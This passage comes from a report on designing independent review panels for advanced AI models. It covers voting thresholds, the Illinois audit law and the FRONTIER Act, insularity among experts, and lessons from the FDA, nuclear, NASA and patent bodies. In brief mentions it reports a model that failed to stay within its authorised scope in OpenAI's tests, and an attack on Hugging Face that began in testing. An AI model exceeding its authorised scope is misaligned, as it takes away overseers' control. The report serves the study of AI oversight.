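| 9 | 0.002% | 96% | 0.05% |

If approving an unsafe model is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the panel should require six votes to approve, and if it is 99 times as bad, eight. The threshold also depends on what share of the models that reach the panel are unsafe. If only a tenth are, a model that gets five votes has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, so a bare majority is enough at the nine-to-one ratio.

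Under an eight-vote rule, the panel would refuse 80% of safe models, which no developer or government would tolerate for long. Better evidence would reduce mistakes while refusing far fewer safe models. If better tests raised each member's accuracy from 70% to 85%, a panel using the six-vote rule would approve about 0.06% of unsafe models and refuse 3.4% of safe ones. The panel can also lower *R* by offering a limited release instead of refusing outright.

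Shared judgement makes unanimous votes less reassuring than they look. If members follow a shared judgement half the time, a model approved nine to nil still has a 29% chance of being unsafe. At eight to one the chance is only 0.3%, because in this simplified calculation a split vote can only happen when members judge independently. Unanimous approval is not grounds for rejecting a model, but the risk of shared judgement is a good reason for members to write down their own views before the discussion and to vote simultaneously.

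Nobody can measure *A* and *R* precisely, and their ratio is partly a question of values, so an elected government or a regulator should set it. The FRONTIER Act bill similarly treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. But it gives reviewers no method for comparing a faster cure for a disease with a small chance of a deadly attack.

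### Drug votes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a new drug. The experts read the company's evidence and the agency's analysis, then question both sides in public. They vote simultaneously, but the FDA can ignore the result.

The FDA departs from its committees' recommendations fairly often, but researchers disagree about the usual direction. A team at Yale found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. A team at Harvard studied drug votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote but turned down only 67% after an unfavourable one, so it overruled unfavourable votes more often than favourable ones. Part of the difference probably comes from timing, because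 the FDA may first reject a drug and then approve it years later on new data.

The Harvard figures show that an unfavourable vote makes a drug's approval less likely but doesn't rule it out, though neither count shows who was right. The FDA also decides whether to consult a panel at all. According to the Harvard figures, it held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

What the panel is asked also matters. In November 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted that the main positive trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, none voted that it was, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain. It had not asked the committee whether that was a sufficient reason, and three members resigned after the approval. An AI panel should therefore have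 a chance to comment on any new argument for release that appears after its vote.

### The reactor committee since 1956

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives US nuclear regulators an independent opinion on reactor safety. In a June 1956 letter, it advised that there was not enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could operate without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a construction permit two months later and did not publish the letter.

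Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law. The committee had to review each application for a power reactor, and its reports became public, but the regulator still did not have to follow its advice. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in Fermi 1, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, so the accident does not show who was right in 1956.

The committee has had more influence when it raised a specific problem early enough for a company to fix it. While reviewing NuScale's small reactor in 2020, the committee worried that water with too little boron could flow into the core after some accidents. Boron absorbs neutrons, so a shortage could restart the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the committee then supported approval, with some questions left for later applicants. An early, specific objection may do more good than a negative vote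 after the company has finished its product and announced a date.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The committee was to focus its reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also told the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The committee must still review applications, because a president cannot repeal the 1957 law by executive order, but its reviews can become much narrower.

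The argument for the order is reasonable, since a full review of the tenth copy of a reactor adds little. But somebody has to decide what is novel, and staff with a deadline have a reason to call a change minor. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS. AI developers would face the same temptation, and they change their products far more often.

### What AI laws do with a negative opinion

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of advanced AI developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Earlier laws in California and New York set safety and transparency rules but did not require such audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create a yearly audit and a stricter assessment by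 licensed *independent verification organisations*. The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both federal reviews would also apply to them.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Audits start in 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
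| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the rules | $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company followed its own written rules. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, told legislators that the state was making private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Checking a company against its own rules partly answers this complaint, because it is less subjective than judging whether the rules are good enough. But vague rules will make the audit easy to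 pass.

A bad audit will not by itself stop a model. The company has to publish a redacted version of the audit, and the Illinois attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, may seek penalties. Hunton writes that state officials also get redacted copies, while National Law Review writes that they get the full reports. If the copies are redacted, the attorney general would find it hard to prove a violation because crucial details would be missing.

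The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the developer choose and pay a licensed verifier, which sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is good enough. The under secretary gets the result within 30 days of the original report. If new information or a change to the model later invalidates a favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report that. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check that somebody else can reproduce a result.

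The model can stay on sale throughout. The bill requires the developer to say how it will respond to the corrections but does not directly require it to make them, although future regulations might. The verifier cannot suspend or restrict the model itself. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then do either. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.

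This leaves a wide gap between problems that only prompt a recommendation and those that count as emergencies. A verifier might find that a developer's monitoring is poor and likely to fail within a year, which is serious but not imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early. An obvious first step would be to require companies to correct serious faults by a fixed date.

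The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to be cautious. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. It faces no comparable penalty for criticising a safe model. This makes sense if wrong approvals do far more harm than unwarranted criticism, but it may also lead to long lists of recommendations that mainly protect the verifier. Because developers choose their verifiers, verifiers also have a reason to be lenient, and it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

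The bill's future is uncertain. In September one of its sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own new audit duties. On 19 November Obernolte's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that no new bill text had followed a week later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

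Broadband Breakfast points out that the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The power might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test with an unreleased model.

### When the developer refuses its own model

None of these outside reviewers can halt a release the way OpenAI did in September 2026. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It did so without a hearing, a referral or a finding of imminent catastrophe.

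OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release is good evidence that a company can hold back its own product when the commercial cost is high, but weaker evidence that internal review is reliable. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and outsiders cannot count how often it released a model despite staff doubts. OpenAI also chose the tests and can reverse the decision. Shelving a public release does not necessarily stop a company from using the model internally, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

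A developer could give an outside panel some of this power by promising in its safety framework not to release a model without the panel's approval. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that ignored a refusal would be breaking the law, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. But the bill lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days of a significant change. For the promise to be binding, the law would also have to stop a developer from withdrawing it while the panel is reviewing a model.

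## What specialist depth adds and how expert groups become insular

Even a panel that can block a release will do little good if its members miss the danger. Specialists should miss less than other people, but they have often trained together, use the same tools and know the people whose work they review. A group becomes *insular* when shared training, employers, friends or assumptions narrow its judgement. This can happen to people with no money at stake, so the rules on shares and fees do little to prevent it.

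### What depth should add

A good specialist notices an odd detail that others would overlook, knows which record would explain it, and doubts a confident explanation that doesn't fit the facts. A panel could test its members for these skills with old cases whose causes are known.

To test whether reviewers notice anomalies, the organisers could plant faults in a case file and count how many each reviewer finds. They would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every fault. Suppose a specialist finds 80% of the planted faults but also objects to 40% of the sound items, while a generalist finds 50% of the faults and objects to 13% of the sound items. Psychologists compare such results with this measure:

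d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The specialist scores 0.84 + 0.25 and the generalist scores 0 + 1.13, both about 1.1. So this specialist is harsher but no better at telling a fault from a sound item. If the specialist had objected to only 13% of the sound items, the score would have been about 2.0, a real gain from depth.

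The organisers could test whether reviewers ask for the right evidence by leaving out a crucial record, such as the date a stronger model replaced a weaker one, and seeing who requests it. They could test whether reviewers resist confident explanations by giving half of them a plausible but wrong summary from the developer before they read the evidence. The difference between the two groups' conclusions would show how far the summary misled those who read it. Specialists might do worse than generalists on this second test if the summary used the language of their field.

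No AI review body appears to have published tests like these. The best evidence on closeness to a subject comes from scientists' reviews of one another's research proposals.

### Better informed but more favourable

Committees of working scientists advise the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on which medical research to fund. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), gives detailed results for 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

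Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more often, so simply comparing applicants by their number of close reviewers would have mixed up closeness with merit. She therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the committee but different numbers of permanent members among them. Permanent members serve for four years and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications at a meeting, whereas temporary members assess one or two. Applicants whose close reviewers were permanent members were therefore close to people with more influence, without being better scientists.

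She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants usually describe research that is nearly finished, and they often publish it even if they get no money. Li counted the later citations of articles that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. Leaving out some controls, she then estimated:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × closeness + *c* × quality + *d* × closeness × quality

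The term *b* measures favour, the advantage that close applicants have regardless of the quality of their work. The term *d* measures better information, because it is positive if decisions follow quality more closely when a reviewer knows the area.

Permanent members close to an applicant's work both favoured the applicant and judged quality better. Favour from one additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%, which is roughly the gain from a proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better. An extra 100 citations' worth of quality raised the chance by 1.09 points when a permanent member was close to the work, but by only 0.67 points otherwise. Strong applicants therefore gained from both the favour and the better judgment, while weak ones risked having their faults noticed. When Li followed the same applicants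 from one meeting to another, quality hardly predicted funding unless a reviewer was close to the work.

On balance, closeness helped a little. The draft estimates that if committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, the research they funded would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the figure at around 3% for the published study. The published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

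Differences between committees were much larger. A one-standard-deviation improvement in an application raised its chance of funding by 6.3% in the median committee and by 13.3% in a committee at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded, perhaps because those committees wanted to support newcomers. How a committee works may therefore matter more than how close its members are to the subject.

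The favour that Li measured persisted even though the NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, colleagues and former advisers from discussing or voting on their proposals. She may have underestimated it, because if a whole field cites its established researchers too generously, favouring them will look like good judgement.

### Closer experts who gave lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The experiment took place in a real grant competition at an American medical school for ideas about diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10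 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured how far these overlapped with the keywords of each reviewer's own papers. The reviewers closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than the most distant ones. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap cannot be explained by the closest reviewers receiving worse proposals. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places in the ranking.

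Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's problems when their own work is close to it. They found little sign that reviewers were marking down rivals. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased, with no sudden drop for the nearest competitors, and the pattern was similar for junior and senior reviewers. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, also reports a study in which the harshest criticism often came from reviewers who knew the field best.

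But nobody knows which proposals in the experiment were good, so the close reviewers may have found real faults, or they may have been harsher without being more accurate, like the specialist in the example above. Boudreau and colleagues report one indirect sign of accuracy. When they removed individual reviewers' quirks from the scores, the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the wider group's, so the experts seemed to be responding to something the others had missed. This evidence is weak because a prejudice shared by the experts would have the same effect.

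Both close and distant reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. This part of the study was not randomised, so those proposals may have been worse in ways the researchers could not measure.

### Why closeness helps in one study and hurts in the other

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "close" | The reviewer had cited the applicant | The reviewer had published on similar topics |
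| Applicant's identity | Known | Hidden |
| How reviewers worked | Committee discussion, then anonymous scores | Alone |
| Measure of quality | Later citations | None |
| Effect of closeness | Better chance of funding | Lower score |

The results probably differ largely because the studies define "close" differently. A scientist who cites someone has usually found that person's work useful, whereas two scientists who share keywords may think each other's work is poor. (Boudreau and colleagues say Li used applicants' citations of reviewers, but she used reviewers' citations of applicants, which applicants can't easily manipulate.) Reviewers in Li's study could also recognise applicants and argue for them in a meeting. Both results could hold for the same reviewer, who might spot more faults in an anonymous proposal but forgive more of them in one from an admired colleague.

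An AI review panel could hide the developer's name when members first read transcripts or test results. This would help only a little, because there are so few developers that members would often guess the name from the model's style.

Neither study shows whether close experts are better at judging safety. Grant reviewers choose the most promising ideas from many and can accept a few failures, while a safety reviewer usually judges one system and has to avoid a rare disaster, a skill that citations do not measure. If safety reviewers also distrust novel ideas, this could help or harm their judgment. It is sensible to be wary of a novel argument that a model is safe, but a reviewer who distrusts a novel warning might dismiss the only member who has understood the danger.

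### Four routes to insularity

A panel may recruit from a single network, because chairs appoint people they know to be competent and those people recommend their colleagues. This can make the panel narrower even when every appointment is a good one. Carrell, Figlio and Lusher studied nearly 8,000 submissions to an economics journal and looked for shared co-authors, the same doctoral programme, membership of the same research network, and a current or past employer in common at the same time. An AI panel could record the same ties among its members, which a form covering only shares and fees would not reveal.

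Members from different networks may still use the same methods. If every evaluator uses the same software to run an agent through its tasks, a fault in that software will mislead all of them, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The same can happen if they all trust a model's written reasoning as a true record of why it acted. As the section on sign-off explained, adding members who share an error does little to correct it.

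Reviewers may also depend on good relations with the companies they review. When Wijk and colleagues edited their Hugging Face report, for example, they were wary of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. Their reason for caution was public-spirited, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal it.

Finally, a panel may defer to its most specialised member. This often makes sense because the others know less about the subject, but it becomes dangerous when they stop preparing or when they also defer on a neighbouring subject that the specialist doesn't know well. Experiments suggest that people do not always defer to specialists. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes trials in which reviewers of research projects saw other people's scores and could then change their own. Whether those people worked in a similar field had no measurable effect.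 But the reviewers saw only scores, and an eloquent specialist in the same room may be harder to ignore.

### What NASA's experts had come to accept

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA set up an investigation board the same day under an existing plan, which assigned most seats to the holders of particular posts. The first members therefore included safety chiefs from the Air Force and Navy, accident specialists from two civilian transport bodies, and the head of a NASA research centre. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board.

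The plan saved time, but members of Congress objected that NASA had written the board's charter and supplied its staff. Nearly all the first members also worked for the federal government, many of them in military aviation safety. NASA loosened the charter, Gehman brought in independent staff, and five more people joined in the following weeks, bringing the board to 13. The five were an aerospace professor who had run the Air Force, a retired industrial executive, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, a specialist in space policy, and Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

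In August 2003 the board reported that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas got in through the hole during re-entry. NASA's own design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam loss was visible on more than 80% of the 79 flights with photographs. Each safe landing made the loss look less serious, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets, and NASA launched the next shuttle without fixing the fault. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had studied *Challenger*, called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

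These experts' experience was part of the problem. They had far more evidence than any outsider that shuttles could survive foam strikes, but no good explanation of why the next strike would also be harmless.

During the flight, engineers who had seen film of the strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The board found that the engineers were expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe. To estimate the damage, the engineers used a computer model based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Managers were also reassured by a respected specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who did not think the strike was dangerous. He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the foam had hit.

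In July 2003 the board fired a piece of foam at one of these panels, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. Many people at NASA had doubted that such light material could do this. Scott Hubbard, the head of the NASA centre and the board's only serving NASA official, led the tests. An insider helped produce the most persuasive evidence against his own agency's belief, which is a good reason to keep some insiders on an investigation.

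The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The outsiders added to the board probably helped it reach this conclusion, but nobody can know what the original members would have written without them.

### The overlap between AI's evaluators and its reviewers

Experts on advanced AI are scarce, so the same people may test models, investigate incidents and advise governments. The EU's Scientific Panel is the clearest case because the European Commission publishes its members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. Most of the 60 members work in academia, and others work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society.

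Going by the names on the list and their public careers, at least four members have founded or worked for organisations that test advanced models: Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. They make up about 7% of the panel. This count leaves out members who work on evaluation in other ways, such as Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the AI auditing proposal described earlier.

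If the Commission drew a rapporteur and two contributors at random, the chance of getting at least one of these four would be:

1 − C(56,3) / C(60,3) = 1 − 27,720 / 34,220 ≈ 19%

In practice the chance is probably higher for a case about testing, since the Commission would look for people who have run tests.

Wijk also took part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which the panel may need to discuss. The European Commission has not said which incidents the panel covered at its special meeting in October.

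His declaration at appointment could not have described an inquiry that began about eight weeks later. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants required experts to update their declarations when a change of circumstances made it necessary. Nothing here suggests misconduct. The METR report names its investigators, and a panel discussing the attack should consult someone who had read the transcripts.

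If the panel had to judge whether that investigation was thorough enough, one member would be judging his own work. He could answer the others' questions and then leave the drafting and voting to them. Members from Apollo Research could do the same if the panel considered Apollo's assessment of OpenAI. A form that covers only financial interests would probably miss both cases, so members should also declare the investigations and evaluations they recently worked on.

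### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for having members write their judgements separately. In experiments since the 1980s, psychologists have given each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. Groups spend most of their time on the shared facts and often miss an answer that depends on combining the unshared ones. If members write down their views before the discussion, along with what they know that colleagues may not, the group at least sees the unshared facts.

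Having members write down their views before a discussion also preserves opinions that the discussion would change. In the trials in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, which involved 369 evaluators and 97 projects, reviewers lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more readily than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A safety panel might welcome the extra caution, but it should know whether nine members found a problem independently or eight of them followed one pessimist. The written views would show this, and they take very little effort to collect.

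The evidence for an assigned critic is weaker. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suggest that a colleague who really disagrees makes a group think harder than one who has been told to argue the other side. People can discount an objection if they know the speaker doesn't believe it. A panel could instead read its members' written judgements and give the critic's job to whoever has the most serious doubts. If nobody has doubts, an assigned critic is still better than none.

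Outside members can question assumptions that a field has stopped noticing, but the evidence that they do comes mostly from individual cases such as *Columbia*. Distant reviewers gave higher scores in the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, so an outsider may well be easier to satisfy than a specialist. Li's grant study suggests that replacing close experts would make decisions slightly worse. It would be safer to keep the specialists and add one or two people from fields such as accident investigation or nuclear safety, with the right to a written answer to any question they ask. Rotation could also help, but it would do little if each new member came from the same few organisations.

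In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the use of a second panel by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected more than half of those the other had accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave similar results. Organisers can therefore use a second panel to find out how much of a decision was luck, which they can't learn from a single panel.

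A second review is much less useful against shared assumptions when both groups come from the same community, as the two NeurIPS committees did. To test an AI panel's assumptions, the second group should come partly from another discipline, use different tools and see the evidence before the first group's conclusion. This would take more time from already scarce experts, so it makes sense mainly for the most dangerous models and for incidents whose cause is still in dispute.

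## Specialised and generalist review bodies compared

A government can also guard against insularity by choosing a *generalist* body, which covers many technologies or risks, over a *specialised* body, which covers one. Both kinds have existed for decades, but it is hard to tell which works better because the countries and industries that chose different kinds also differ in their laws, technology and wealth.

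Aviation had independent investigators before most industries did, and flying is now very safe. *Flying is the safest way to travel* attributes that early start to the joint development of aircraft technology and investigators' methods, the international nature of commercial flying, and public and political pressure after major crashes. The same pressures would probably have made flying safer under almost any investigator.

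Serious accidents are also too rare for a direct comparison. Suppose two countries each expect one fatal rail accident a year, and one of them sets up a better investigation board that prevents a fifth of its accidents. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher would have to watch both countries for this many years:

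(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

With 100 near misses a year instead of one accident, three and a half years would be enough. But a good board may also persuade people to report more near misses, which would make its country look more dangerous.

Researchers have therefore used other measures. The most useful is whether a body's decisions were correct, followed by what its reports contain, since people rarely fix a cause that nobody has written down. Counts of reports and recommendations show only how busy a body is, and descriptions of who does what show only which arrangements governments have chosen.

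### One accident investigator or several

Britain has separate investigators for air accidents (since 1915), marine accidents (since 1989) and rail accidents (since 2005), according to the RAC Foundation's *Road collision investigation project final report* (2022). All three are stand-alone branches of the Department for Transport (2020) and investigate only to establish the circumstances and causes of accidents.

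The Netherlands has had a single investigative body, the Dutch Safety Board, since 2005. According to the European Commission, the areas the board can investigate include aviation, other transport, industry, construction, health care and the military. It has a legal duty to look into aviation, shipping, industrial and railway occurrences. In other areas it chooses its cases, and it says it may act when there is considerable social unrest, a chance to learn new lessons or a suspicion of structural faults in a sector. This freedom has let it investigate software as well as physical accidents. In 2021 it published an investigation of security flaws in Citrix products, which many organisations used to give staff remote access to their networks.

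Each country has borrowed from the other approach. The Dutch board can call on associate members with knowledge of particular sectors (Dutch Safety Board, *For Safety*, 2023), and a committee of professionals from the field advises on each investigation (Dutch Safety Board, *Increasing safety through investigation*, 2023). The British branches set up a joint board, the Tri-Branch Management Board, made up of their three chief inspectors and an independent chair. It could arrange for the branches to review one another's methods, agree common positions and deal with threats to their independence (Tri-Branch Management Board, *Terms of Reference and Membership*, 2018). It could not choose cases, set the scope of an investigation, approve reports or judge the replies to recommendations. It decided by consensus and had no budget of its own.

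The published figures cannot show which country has the better system. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that in 2025 it received 783 notifications and opened 24 full investigations, one formal and 23 in the field. It made nine safety recommendations, while the industry voluntarily took 97 significant safety actions as a direct result of the branch's work. That ratio might mean that engineers trust a specialised investigator and act before it publishes, or that the branch asks for little that the industry was unwilling to do.

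Britain again preferred a specialised body when it considered an investigator for road crashes. The RAC Foundation ran a pilot with staff from three police forces and concluded that a new branch should copy the essential features of the three existing accident investigation branches but adapt them to roads. According to Highways Magazine, officials expected the planned branch to provide insight into new technologies, which could include self-driving vehicles. A roads branch would therefore need its own AI specialists or a way to borrow them.

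### What Scandinavian rail investigators found

The closest comparison of investigators comes from Scandinavia. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) read 35 reports on railway accidents that three national boards published in 2008 and 2009. They marked every sentence in the reports' analysis that described a cause, sorted the causes by level, and interviewed two people from each board. They do not name the boards, but the history and unusually broad remit of the one they call board A match those of Sweden's accident investigation authority.

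| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | All transport, plus military, mining, nuclear and chemical accidents | Air, rail, road and sea | Air and rail |
| Employees | 22 | 40 | 14 |
| Rail reports studied | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length | 44 pages | 24 pages | 13 pages |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Causes involving equipment, physical processes or individuals' actions | 72% | 68% | 78% |
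| Causes involving companies and their management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Causes involving regulators, government or relations between organisations | 4% | 5% | 3% |

All three boards concentrated on events close to the accident, which Cedergren and Petersen attribute to the investigators' backgrounds. No board had more than four dedicated rail investigators, most of whom had been train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic controllers or had similar experience. They could recognise a failed brake but had seldom managed or regulated a railway. None of the boards routinely used specialists in psychology or human factors, and none had experts on regulation. *Learning from accident investigations*, an earlier conference paper on the boards, found that about half of all recommendations nevertheless concerned human factors.

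This pattern held whether or not a board used a formal method of investigation. Boards A and B each used one consistently and board C used none, but all three divided their attention between the levels in much the same way.

The boards differed far more in how many causes they found. Board A's reports contained an average of about 21 causes above the level of equipment and individuals, compared with about ten for board B and four for board C. Boards A and B shared specialists across sectors. Board C's air and rail investigators worked in the same building but shared little else, and each group thought its field too specialised for the other to help much. Board B integrated its sectors most closely. It used one method and common training, and its investigators helped colleagues in other sectors with large cases.

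Board B was the best integrated and had the most staff, but its reports named fewer than half as many causes as board A's, so cooperation cannot explain the whole difference. Reports that name more causes are also not necessarily more accurate. All three boards covered several sectors, so the study compares well-integrated boards with a badly integrated one and provides no evidence on single-sector bodies such as Britain's. The study is fairly good evidence of what investigators notice, but it does not measure safety.

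In *Multimodality in transport accidents*, Mauriño (2023) draws on long experience in aviation to distinguish collecting evidence from analysing it. He says investigators still collect evidence much as they did a century ago. They usually do the analysis too, although they are trained mostly in collection, and someone who can work out how an engine failed may know little about why an airline's managers ignored a warning. He also thinks each industry's jargon makes reports hard for outsiders to follow. His paper is an argument rather than a study, but it suggests a sensible division of labour in which people who know the sector collect the evidence and a shared group of analysts helps them interpret it.

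For AI, the investigators' backgrounds probably matter more than the body's name. Six machine-learning engineers in a body with a broad remit would still tend to look for faults in the model.

### Specialised judges and patents

Higher courts review judges' decisions, so researchers can come closer to measuring whether those decisions are correct. Since 1982 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has heard appeals in nearly all patent cases. Before then, regional courts of appeals heard them along with other kinds of cases. Congress also gave the Federal Circuit subjects such as trade, government contracts and veterans' benefits, partly to keep it from becoming too narrow.

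Congress mainly wanted consistency. Rochelle Dreyfuss, a law professor who studied the court in 1989, cited figures from 1945 to 1957 showing that courts in the Fifth Circuit were twice as likely to uphold and enforce a patent as those in the Seventh, which were almost four times as likely to do so as those in the Second. Gaps this large are hard to explain by any differences in the cases each region received, though companies could often choose where to sue. A single court removed the regional differences in the law, and Dreyfuss thought it had also made patent law more precise.

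Specialisation did not make the court fully consistent. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge found in 2004 that its judges were split between two ways of interpreting patent wording, and that the approach taken in a ruling depended partly on which three judges heard the case. An AI board with several panels could have the same problem.

The evidence on accuracy is less favourable to specialists. In 2009 David Schwartz compared ordinary federal trial judges with judges at the International Trade Commission, a US agency whose judges spend most of their time on patent disputes over imports. Both groups decide what the wording of a patent covers, and the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from both, overturned the specialists about as often as the generalists. Schwartz had found in an earlier study that trial judges did not do noticeably better on appeal as they gained experience with these rulings.

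These studies measure agreement with the Federal Circuit, which is only a rough measure of correctness. If the appeals court is itself unpredictable, experience with its rulings will not help a lower judge much. The specialists may also have received harder cases. The results still count against the assumption that people who do only one kind of work must be better at it, particularly when they get little reliable feedback. People who review AI systems get even less, because a dangerous model that nobody misuses looks like a safe one.

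Critics also accuse the Federal Circuit of drifting towards the interests of patent owners. Matthew Henry and John Turner found in 2006 that it was less likely than its predecessors to uphold a trial court's finding that a patent was invalid. The Supreme Court, whose judges are generalists, has corrected the Federal Circuit several times. In 2006 it unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's general rule that a patent owner who wins should get an order stopping the infringement. In 2007 it unanimously found that the Federal Circuit's test for whether an invention is obvious was too rigid.

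Defenders reply that Congress may have wanted stronger patents, in which case the court was doing its job. They can also point to the generalist Supreme Court's 2014 test for when a computer program is too abstract to patent, which lower courts have struggled to apply ever since. In 2020 the Federal Circuit's judges split six to six over whether to rehear a case on the patent eligibility of a method for making car driveshafts, and some of them asked the Supreme Court for clearer guidance.

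The safest lesson for AI is that specialists should make the technical findings and generalists should review the broader rules built on them. For example, a specialised panel could decide whether a test showed what a developer claims, and a court or a body with a wider remit could decide whether the panel's standard of proof is reasonable.

### Whether one industry makes capture easier

*Capture* is the tendency of a reviewer to serve the interests of those it reviews. Economists and lawyers have long suspected that an agency with a single industry is especially vulnerable to it, and the law professor Jonathan Macey made this case in 1992. An agency that regulates only airlines hears mostly from airlines, and its staff acquire skills that mainly airlines will pay for. If the industry shrinks, the agency may shrink with it. In an agency that also regulates railways and trucks, the industries'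 interests often differ, so officials hear opposing arguments, and they can later find work in more than one industry.

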